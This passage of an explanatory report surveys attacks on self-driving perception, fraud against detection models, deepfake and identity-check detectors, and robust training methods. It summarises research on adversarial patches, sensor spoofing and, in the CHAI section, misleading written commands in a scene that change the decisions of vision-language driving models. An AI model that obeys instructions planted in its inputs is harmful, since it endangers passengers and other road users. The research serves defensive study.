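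Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of a small robot car that steered by a single camera. Over ten trials, the projection shifted the robot's steering by an average of 0.27 from its normal value, without any access to its software. Overwriting the steering output inside the software shifted it by 0.72. The robot moved at walking pace, though, and had no lidar or special defences. Shuvo and Hossain also note that an earlier projector attack worked only at night.

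### The appearance of other vehicles

A road sign is visible for a few seconds, but a car may follow the same vehicle for several minutes. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used this longer exposure to divert a car to a destination the attacker had chosen. A screen on the back of the lead vehicle switched between patterns that nudged the following car's steering in different directions. The lead vehicle tracked the car's response with a rear-facing camera and changed the pattern accordingly.

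Sun and colleagues tested two driving models, TCP and the vision-language model SimLingo, in the CARLA simulator. Each model drove to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three, because the car had another chance to return to its own route at every junction. The diverted cars mostly drove normally. They ran no red lights but failed to stop properly at two of five stop signs.

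On one route, the researchers repeated the attack under 14 combinations of weather and light. It failed in three, two with heavy rain and one with a low sun reflecting off the lead vehicle. Although rain harms a self-driving car's perception, here it also blurred the pattern enough to stop the attack.

The physical test was much simpler. A small indoor robot car followed another with a phone screen on its back. In one room, patterns on the screen turned the following car's steering by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 13.1 degrees to the right, compared with about 1 degree without a pattern. This shows that the patterns can work through a real camera. But the robot was always instructed to go straight, so the test did not show that an attacker could divert a real car through several junctions.

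### Light, sound and interference aimed at cameras

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. Sound waves can blur the picture by disturbing the motion sensors in an image stabiliser, and electromagnetic interference can add coloured bands.

In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated both effects, as well as slight digital changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there. They tested two driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route in CARLA. The test was closed-loop, meaning each driving decision affected what the cameras recorded next. They altered only the camera images and left the lidar data correct.

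The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.

| Attack on the cameras | Driving model | No attack | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
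| Blur | Transfuser | 100 | 0.1 | 18 | 36 |
| Blur | Interfuser | 74.2 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Severe interference | Transfuser | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Severe interference | Interfuser | 74.2 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |
| False objects (stronger version) | Transfuser | 100 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 |
| False objects (stronger version) | Interfuser | 74.2 | 50 | 35 | 42 |

Blurring every frame reduced Transfuser's score by more than 99% and Interfuser's by 98%. Blurring every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still reduced Transfuser's score to 36.

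The other results are less consistent. Severe interference in every fourth frame did not harm Transfuser, but the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced its score to 21.6. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, because it drove so cautiously in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time. All these scores come from a single route, where one extra collision with a vehicle lowers the score by 40%. The experiment is good evidence that constant blur can disable these two models, but weak evidence about how much the milder attacks matter.

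A driving system can score very low without crashing repeatedly. Under severe interference in every frame, Transfuser scored 0.3 because it completed only 0.3% of the route, with no penalties. Sahu and colleagues applied the damage directly to simulated images, so their experiment doesn't show that someone could aim sound or interference at a moving car accurately enough to cause the same damage.

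The flashing lights on police cars and ambulances can disrupt object detectors even when no one intends an attack. *PaniCar* (Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial driver-assistance systems and standard object detectors with flashing emergency lights in view. The detectors' confidence rose and fell with the flashes, and sometimes dropped below the level needed to report an object. An attacker could reproduce this condition with a similar light, without knowing anything about the model.

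### False lidar returns

A lidar measures distance by timing its light pulses, so an attacker's pulse that reaches the sensor at the right moment makes it record a point where there is no object. A cluster of these points can look like an obstacle, and other interference can hide a real object. Radar is similarly vulnerable, since false radio signals can create a phantom vehicle or make a real one seem to move at a different speed.

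An attacker has to time laser pulses precisely, because an error of ten nanoseconds moves a false point by 1.5 metres, and has to keep hitting a moving sensor. In Khan and colleagues' survey, false signals from lasers or electromagnetic interference were the most common lidar attack, with eight studies. Most of the lidar studies relied at least partly on recorded driving data. Adding false points to a recording shows how a detector responds to them, but it doesn't test how hard it is to make a real sensor record them.

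### Written text as an instruction

A vision-language model can read words in a camera image as well as recognise objects, so a sign may influence it just as a written instruction from its developer would. *CHAI* (Burbano and colleagues, 2025) placed misleading written commands in the scene and found they could change these models' decisions. The tests used driving images and a small robotic vehicle, not a commercial car.

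A driving model has to follow some written instructions from strangers, such as temporary detour signs, so developers can't prevent these attacks by training it to ignore text. People judge whether such a sign is genuine from its shape, position and surroundings. A driving model would have to use the same cues or accept instructions only from a fixed list of official signs.

### Why fooling the model may not fool the car

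According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still have no effect on the driving once tracking, planning and control were included.

Tracking helps explain this. Suppose an attack hides a stopped car from the detector in 70% of frames, and the tracker keeps an object in its description of the scene for ten frames after the last detection. If the misses are independent, the stopped car will be missing from that description only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next, because the two views are almost the same. An attack could then fool the whole driving system if it worked without interruption for half a second at the right moment.

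A tracker can also require several detections before it accepts a new object. At 30 mph, a car whose tracker waited half a second would cover most of the 8 metres to the pavement illusion in that time. But the car would also respond half a second later to a real pedestrian who stepped out from behind a van. Uber's braking delay in Tempe had a similar drawback.

The NDSS paper found that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it once, which partly explains why the commercial sign tests gave mixed results. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work the whole time the car is approaching, because one correct reading is enough for the system to remember the sign. A false sign may need to fool the system only once.

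Maps can help in a similar way. If a map records a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even when its camera misreads the sign. A map can also cast doubt on a speed limit that doesn't fit the road. Maps give little protection against false roadworks or temporary signs, because real ones may also be missing from the map.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how the rest of a driving system affects an attack. They placed printed-style patches in the CARLA simulator and tested three complete driving systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. One kind of patch was meant to stop the car and another to steer it off course.

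The stopping patches worked on all three systems. The colours had to be right, since a patch of random noise and one designed without allowing for the simulator's lighting both failed to stop TCP.

The steering patches at first failed everywhere. They changed the direction that the models in TCP and NEAT planned to take, but the cars did not follow it. Both systems had a rule to ignore the model and steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the planned path pointed too far away from it. The cars stayed in their lane even when the researchers replaced the model's planned direction with a constant left turn. TCP left its lane only after they switched the rule off. Even with the rule off, the patch failed against NEAT, probably because of the controller that converts a planned path into steering.

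The rule protected the steering because GPS provided a second source of information about where the car should go. GPS can't show whether the road ahead is clear, so the car couldn't use it to reject a false reason to stop. Making the car stop is therefore easier than steering it off course, and the attack is serious if it leaves the car standing on a fast road or traps a passenger where an attacker is waiting.

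Wong and colleagues gave the attacker some advantages. The attacker knew the models' internal numbers, and the simulator showed the patches without realistic lighting. None of the three systems used lidar, which might have shown that the road was clear. But the researchers also calculated that TCP's GPS rule made steering attacks impossible in at least about 30% of locations in the simulated town, and it might not prevent them elsewhere.

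This is hard to reconcile with the attack by Sun and colleagues, which also diverted TCP on 34 of 39 routes. Unlike a fixed patch, their screen could respond to the car's movements, but that would not help if a GPS rule completely overrode the model's output. The two teams used different versions of CARLA and different test routes, and their copies of TCP may have had different rules. Testing the moving screen on Wong and colleagues' version of TCP, with the GPS rule on and then off, would show how much protection the rule gives.

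### Attacks on sensor fusion

Using several sensors makes an attack harder if the attacker has to fool all of them at once. How much harder depends on the attacker's goal and on how the system combines their data.

Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 30% of the time and the lidar 30% of the time, independently. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to make it brake for a phantom obstacle, which works 9% of the time. Hiding a real obstacle requires fooling at least one sensor, which works 51% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the two figures swap. Real fusion systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they face the same tradeoff between ignoring false objects and noticing real ones.

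Transfuser and Interfuser failed almost completely in the blur experiment even though their lidar data was undamaged. TransFuser++ similarly failed at the printed wall despite having lidar. They may have learned during training to depend on cameras for information that lidar alone could not provide, such as whether a traffic light was red.

Khan and colleagues found only seven studies that attacked fused systems. Some of those manipulated just one sensor, and very few coordinated an attack across several. One that did used specially made objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar together. Another study placed false lidar points so that they agreed with the camera. This is possible because a camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance, so false points at several distances can all match the same part of the image.

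The survey also criticises the many papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor and propose fusion as the defence without testing whether it would stop that attack. Khan and colleagues argue that the fusion software is itself a target, because an attacker who makes two sensors agree on a false object can get the system's cross-check to confirm it.

The survey's own demonstration of an attack on camera-lidar fusion is weak. The researchers added a picture of a pedestrian and a matching cluster of lidar points to a recorded street scene. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car in the same scene. But the detector was PointPillars, which the survey elsewhere describes as using only lidar data. If they used it in that form, the false lidar points alone caused the detection, and the experiment did not test fusion. They also edited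 the data directly and do not claim that the attack would work on a real car under all conditions.

### Is there any confirmed criminal use?

None of the studies discussed here documents a criminal using one of these attacks on a public road. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the studies are technical experiments and a survey of academic papers, not searches of police or insurance records. An attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards, because once someone has switched off a projector or driven away with a screen, the victim's data may look much like an ordinary perception failure.

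Criminals may also have little reason to use these methods. Someone who wants to stop a driverless car can put a real obstacle in front of it, which takes no knowledge of the model and works in the rain. Elaborate attacks would mainly help someone who wanted to make the failure look like an accident or take a passenger somewhere without the passenger noticing.

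## How do fraud and deception exploit models trained on past cases?

A fraudster makes money whenever a bank's model mistakes a fraud for an ordinary payment, whereas criminals gain little from confusing a driverless car. Banks, insurers and online shops train fraud-detection models on past cases confirmed as honest or fraudulent. The model gives each new case a risk score, and the company blocks or investigates those with high scores. Fraudsters notice which attempts succeed and repeat them, so the kinds of fraud that the model misses become more common.

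Suppose a model catches 95% of frauds of a known kind and 50% of frauds of a new kind. If 90 out of 100 frauds are of the known kind and 10 are of the new kind, it catches 85.5 + 5 = 90.5 of them. If the proportions reverse, it catches 9.5 + 45 = 54.5. It then misses 45.5 frauds instead of 9.5, although it is no worse at detecting either kind. The same arithmetic applies to the pedestrian detector at night, except that here the offenders choose the proportions.

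Fraudsters have good reason to switch to the new kind of fraud. An attempt of the known kind succeeds 5% of the time and one of the new kind 50%, so the new kind would pay twice as much per attempt even if each success brought in only a fifth as much money. After the reversal, the model would need to catch 90% of the new kind to catch 90.5 frauds again.

British figures show a change of this sort. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers scams in which victims make the payment themselves. In one group of scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but a criminal supplies false account details. The share of losses from these scams fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In the other group, the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster selling a fake investment or goods that never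 arrive. Losses from these scams rose by 35% in a year, to £437 million.

Banks can stop some redirected payments by checking whether the payee's name matches the account. The check is little use when the victim intends to pay the fraudster. The figures are consistent with offenders moving to whatever the defences miss, but they don't prove that the check caused the change, since criminals may also have found more victims online.

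### Strategic classification

The formal treatment of this problem is strategic classification, which Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set up as a game between two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a classifier f that accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). The second, Contestant, has an input x and can change it to y at a cost c(x, y). Contestant's payoff is

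f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, who therefore changes the input only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants the right answer for the original input, so its payoff is the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), where h(x) is the right answer and Δ(x) is the input after Contestant's change.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05 on the scale above. A family will then buy up to 39 books to get in. If the school announces that it requires more than 100 books, every family with at least 62 will qualify. If it instead announces a minimum of 140, it will admit exactly the children it wanted, because a family with 101 books will buy 39 more, while a family with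 100 would need 40 and won't buy them.

Under this solution, families who deserved a place also have to buy books they don't need, and Jury's payoff doesn't count that expense. The solution also depends on the price of books. If some families could get books at a fifth of the price, they could add 199, and a home with almost no books would pass the cutoff of 140. Similarly, a fraudster who buys stolen personal data in bulk may spend less to look like a good customer than a real customer would.

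For costs of this simple kind, Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms that learn a nearly optimal classifier from labelled examples. For costs in general, they proved that even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the game within a wider theory of models whose publication changes the data they later receive, as with the lender whose applicants all bought Oxford shoes.

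Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the purpose of the spam. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and with large errors in the estimated costs. A company can apply the same idea by relying on features that are expensive for an offender to change, without solving the full game-theoretic problem.

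Companies often keep their models secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions.

### What the official loss figures count

A fraud may get past a model, a person or both, and official figures do not separate these cases. UK Finance divides losses by whether the account holder approved the payment. In 2025, criminals took £703.4 million through unauthorised payments, such as purchases with stolen card details. They took another £576.4 million through authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines as tricking someone into sending money to a fraudster posing as a genuine payee.

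Neither total measures how often models fail, because fraud that deceives a person and fraud that gets past a model overlap. Many of the unauthorised card payments in the first total began with a criminal persuading a customer to reveal a one-time passcode. The authorised payments in the second total also passed the bank's own checks.

American figures are even weaker evidence about models, because they come from victims' complaints. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded losses of $8.6 billion from investment scams in 2025 and $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a colleague or supplier. Both usually work by deceiving a person. Card and cheque fraud came to only $282 million, less than half of the £594.9 million that UK Finance recorded for cards alone in a much smaller country, probably because cardholders whose bank refunds them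 rarely complain to the FBI.

The FBI also counted crimes involving AI separately for the first time. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, over 22,000 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, or about 7% of all investment-scam losses. The share could be low because most victims can't recognise AI, as iTnews infers, or because most scammers didn't use it. The FBI acknowledges that its count may be too low. A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't show that a detection model failed.

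### Deepfake detectors and newer generators

A deepfake is an image, recording or video created or altered with AI to look or sound real. Developers train detectors on fakes from the generators available at the time, but new generators keep appearing.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on material that people came across in 2024. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the public could submit suspicious media, and some came from posts that X users flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

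Seven people labelled the items by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, such as mouth movements that did not match the sound. They left out anything they could not classify. The team leader checked a sample of the others' labels and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels, mostly over whether an item was clear enough to classify.

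The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of AUCs for three openly available detectors of each type, and the AUC of the best commercial one.

| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After extra training on part of it | Best commercial detector |
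|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues summarise the losses as 50% of the AUC for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the three video detectors in the table lost about 41% on average. These percentages understate the damage because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A detector that falls from 1.00 to 0.52 has lost 48% of its AUC but nearly all of its ability to distinguish fakes from genuine material.

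The test items are probably harder to judge than the average clip online, because people submitted items they couldn't judge. The commercial audio result may be too high, because when sources did not settle whether a recording was fake, the team labelled it fake only if it had audible signs and at least two commercial detectors agreed. No commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on any medium, and *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the measured figures were markedly lower than vendors' marketing claims.

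The detectors lost accuracy partly because their training data didn't cover some kinds of fakes. Two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, than on other clips. After these detectors were trained on 60% of the collection, including other diffusion videos, the gap on the remaining clips shrank to 5.4%. The image detectors improved much less, possibly because there were too few images to train on.

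The training and test clips both dated from 2024, so that experiment couldn't show how a retrained detector would do against the next year's generators. *DF26* (2026) tested detectors on newer video generators. Two detectors that analyse changes over time had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.92 on an established benchmark, but 0.50 and 0.63 on the newer videos.

AUC can also make a weak detector look more useful than it is. A newsroom or bank has to choose a cutoff that keeps false alarms to a tolerable number. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors at cutoffs that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine videos. On average, they caught 6.0% to 7.5% of the fakes from openly available generators and 2.8% to 6.4% of those from closed ones. Flagging 5% of videos at random would have caught 5% of the fakes.

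Deepfake detectors may do well on old benchmarks by using shortcuts. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to these shortcuts. The paper investigates this by training only a simple linear classifier on the features of a general-purpose model that was never trained to detect fakes. If the classifier does well on a benchmark, a detector can pass that benchmark without learning any forensic skill.

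### Identity checks by selfie

Someone who opens a bank account online often must photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or a short video. Software checks whether the document is genuine and whether its photograph matches the selfie. A liveness check then looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes these systems as requiring applicants to pass both the face match and the liveness check.

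In a presentation attack, an impostor shows something false to the camera, such as a printed photograph or a replayed video. In an injection attack, the impostor replaces the camera's feed with a false one. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) gives the example of software that poses as a physical camera and delivers a synthetic or altered face. A trained model can detect a presentation attack from paper texture or screen glare, but an injected video may contain neither.

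Liveness models also perform significantly worse with unfamiliar types of attack, new cameras or new surroundings, according to *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026).

The best independent evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tested commercial systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 18 systems that try to detect presentation attacks, six of them active (the user had to do something) and 12 passive. Three active systems and one passive system let through few enough attacks to meet the DHS minimum standard. The passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

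The document checks did worse, with five of the seven systems accepting too many fraudulent documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

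Face matching was the strongest of the three, but its average error is also a poor guide to security, because an impostor may be able to choose a target with a similar demographic background. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system wrongly matched people of similar background about 11 times as often as randomly chosen pairs.

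A system can pass these liveness tests and remain open to injection, because the tests cover only what someone shows to the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers testing against such presentation attacks, while a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, now requires independent testing against injection.

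### Payments, insurance claims and refunds

Few payments are fraudulent, which limits how a bank can respond to a new kind of fraud. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at about one transaction in 10,000. Suppose a model catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest payments. In a million payments, it will catch 95 of 100 frauds and flag about 1,000 honest payments, so only about 9% of the payments it flags will be fraudulent. If the bank lowered the threshold for flagging payments to catch more of a new fraud, it would also flag many more honest ones.

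Researchers in this field call gradual concept shift "concept drift". For example, a pattern of purchases that was almost always honest may become typical of fraud. A bank can correct for this only once it knows which recent payments were fraudulent, and that takes time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a delay of several days for most card transactions and months to years for insurance claims, while *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 30 to 180 days for fraud detection. The delay probably varies with how soon the victim notices and how long a dispute takes. UK Finance says victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened.

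Delays in reporting fraud also make the model look better than it is. Suppose the bank immediately confirms the 54.5 of 100 frauds that the model catches after the mix reverses, but victims have so far reported only 10 of the 45.5 it missed. The bank then knows of 64.5 frauds and calculates a catch rate of 54.5 / 64.5, or 84%.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this bias from an ordinary delay in receiving labels. If the delay doesn't depend on the model's decision or the right answer, the measured accuracy is only out of date. The bias arises when the chance of getting a label depends on either of them. A refused payment is an extreme case, since the bank may never find out whether it was legitimate.

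Some methods try to detect the change without waiting for labels. One estimates a model's accuracy from its own confidence, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that this typically overestimates performance under concept drift, because the confidence becomes unreliable. Others look for changes in the inputs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) adapts statistical process control, which factories use to notice when a machine starts to malfunction. The team, from American Express, found that its method detected drift more reliably than earlier ones when computing power was limited.

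Such methods can detect only changes in the inputs, so they may find nothing if a new fraud looks like an ordinary payment in everything the bank records. Investment scams can come close to this, since UK Finance notes that they often start with small payments that don't appear unusual.

Insurance claims and refund requests are also vulnerable, because companies often judge them from evidence the customer supplies. A customer can now use AI to fake a photograph of a dented car, a broken plate or a receipt. If a company's model learnt from photographs taken when such fakes were hard to make, a convincing picture of damage was good evidence in its training data. The same picture is weaker evidence today, which is an example of concept drift.

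Adding an image detector may not help much. The images in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* all contain faces, so its results don't directly measure detection of false damage. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, reports that detectors' performance on text-heavy images such as documents varies sharply with the layout and can get worse after JPEG compression, which genuine uploads often go through too.

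### Retraining, provenance marks and checks outside the model

Frequent retraining can help a model keep up with a changing threat, but it takes time. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detection system built for regular updates, and the gains in audio on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* show how much recent examples can help. However, a company has to obtain labels for new fraud before training on it, and then test the new model. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that observation periods of 120 days or more are common when payment companies evaluate fraud models. In the earlier example with 100 attempted frauds a day, the old model misses 36 more frauds a day after the mix reverses, or 4,320 over 120 days, and offenders can start looking for a third kind of fraud during that time.

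A company can get less biased labels by investigating some cases at random, including ones that the model would have ignored. This is expensive when fraud is rare. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 10,000 payments will contain about one fraud. Companies can sample riskier payments more heavily, but their idea of what is risky comes partly from the model they want to check.

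Provenance marks avoid the problem of recognising a fake from its content. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a photograph, which lets others check where the file came from and whether anyone has altered it since. A generator can add a watermark to everything it produces. These marks help when they are present, but a missing mark is weak evidence either way, since most genuine photographs don't have a signature and not every generator adds a watermark. A signature also doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged accident.

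Other checks use information that the model doesn't have. An insurer can send someone to inspect the car, and a shop can ask for the broken plate back. For selfies, *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal* proposes recording how the phone moves while the customer takes the picture. The paper tests this only on simplified stand-ins for attacks and doesn't claim a complete test against injection. In Hardt and colleagues' game, each of these checks raises the cost of a false input.

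Making fraud harder can reduce the average loss without reducing the number of cases. UK Finance reports that one-time passcodes and other authentication have lowered the average loss per case of card fraud, which fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. Criminals responded by tricking customers into revealing the codes, and the number of cases reached a record 3.8 million.

When a fraudster tricks a customer into making a payment, bank staff may notice signs that a payment model cannot. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, staff learn to recognise customers who may be acting under a fraudster's influence, and they can call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to a branch because the company wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police, who found the roofers waiting outside in their van and arrested them.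 UK Finance credits the scheme with saving customers £58.8 million that year, about a tenth of what they lost to APP fraud, but the scheme can't help a customer who pays from a phone at home.

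## Which training methods make models more robust, and at what cost?

Developers can make a model more robust by changing its training data or its training objective. They can collect or simulate data from conditions missing from the training set, as a bank does when it retrains its fraud model on recent cases. This usually helps with the conditions the new data cover. They can also change the objective so that training penalises errors under the worst condition or the worst attack, and not only on average. This has a mixed record against natural changes in conditions. It works better against small deliberate changes to inputs, but it takes a lot of computing and somewhat lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

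### Collecting, simulating and altering data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that someone who wants to classify cartoons would do best to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. Training on night images produced most of the improvement in the pedestrian detectors described earlier, and training on edited hazard scenes produced most of the improvement in a driving model that braked too weakly.

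Recording rare scenes on real roads is slow. If a scene occurs once per million miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles to record it 100 times, which takes nearly a year at two million miles a week. In a simulator, developers can produce the same scene thousands of times with different light, speeds and positions. Nobody has to label the objects by hand, because the developers placed them.

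Simulated scenes can also introduce a shortcut. If every simulated scene has a child in the road and every real one has an empty road, a model can learn to brake whenever an image looks simulated. Developers can prevent this by simulating empty roads too. Adding simulated hazards also makes hazards more common in training than on the road. If they make up half the training scenes but one in 3,000 in use, the model will predict hazards far too often and may brake for shadows. Counting each simulated hazard less in training corrects this, but also reduces the extra emphasis on hazards that simulation was meant to provide. Simulators are also limited to scenes that somebody thought of.

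Augmentation takes fewer resources. Developers alter the training examples in ways that should not change the answer, such as cropping a photograph or shifting its colours, and keep the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features. In the example of the stars and moons, moving each shape to a random place would have made location useless as a clue, so the network would have had to use something else. Developers need to know which features to remove, because random colour changes are harmless when training a model to tell cats from dogs but would ruin one that reads traffic lights.

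### Training for the worst distribution

Researchers call ordinary training empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the one training distribution with a set U of distributions and minimises the loss under the worst of them:

min over θ  max over Q in U  E_Q[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers. In the simplest version, the training data come in labelled groups, such as day and night, and U contains every possible mix of them. The average loss on a mix can't exceed the loss on its worst group, so this version minimises the loss on the worst group. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups that currently have larger errors.

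On a mostly daytime dataset, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average error, selects pedestrian detector A, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes worst-case error, selects detector B. B is right in 85% of night scenes, compared with 60% for A, but it is two percentage points less accurate on the ordinary test set.

DRO protects only against new mixes of groups that are already in the data. Suppose, as before, that a diagnostic model has two clues, a true feature that is right 80% of the time everywhere and a shortcut. In the training data, which comes from two hospitals, the shortcut is right 95% of the time at one and 85% at the other. A model trained with DRO still relies on the shortcut, because even at the worse hospital its 85% accuracy beats the true feature's 80%. At a third hospital, where the shortcut is right 5% of the time, the model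 is usually wrong.

### Looking for relations that stay the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and others proposed in 2019, uses the difference between the two hospitals as evidence. It looks for features φ on which one classifier w is the best choice in every training environment e:

min over φ, w  Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ φ) in every e

The best weight for a clue is its log-odds. The shortcut's best weight is 2.94 at the first hospital and 1.73 at the second, so no single classifier that uses it is best at both. The true feature's best weight is 1.39 at both. IRM therefore drops the shortcut, and the model is right 80% of the time at all three hospitals. On the training data, that is ten points lower than the shortcut's average of 90%.

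If the shortcut had been equally reliable at both hospitals, comparing them would not have revealed it. A pattern that holds across the training environments also may not hold in the next one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that all such methods, including ERM, assume that something stays the same, and that this assumption can't be tested with the training data.

### Ordinary training as a competitor

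Many papers had reported that specialised methods beat ERM on new domains (a domain is a source or style of data, such as sketches or one camera's photographs). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the comparisons were uneven, so they built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets, and used it to compare ERM with eight alternatives. They left one domain at a time out of training and tested on it. They used the same network and augmentation for every method, and tried each with 20 random choices of settings. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

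They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Labelled data from the hidden domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

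No method beat empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard approach of minimizing average error on the training data, by more than one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit ERM's strong result to a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning, and say the other methods might also improve with further work.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) was designed for cases like Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label varies between domains. When settings were chosen using the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 52.0%. When settings were chosen using labelled data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. IRM could therefore find the better model, but recognising it required data from the new conditions, which a developer could simply have used for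 training.

Later papers help explain why ERM is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) found that specialised methods usually have a smaller gap between familiar and new domains, but their extra penalties can raise the error on the training domains, which may cancel out the benefit. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) similarly attributes most of the differences between methods to a trade-off between fitting the training data and keeping the model simple. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned ordinary training further, including its length and starting point, and beat every specialised method on DomainBed at the time.

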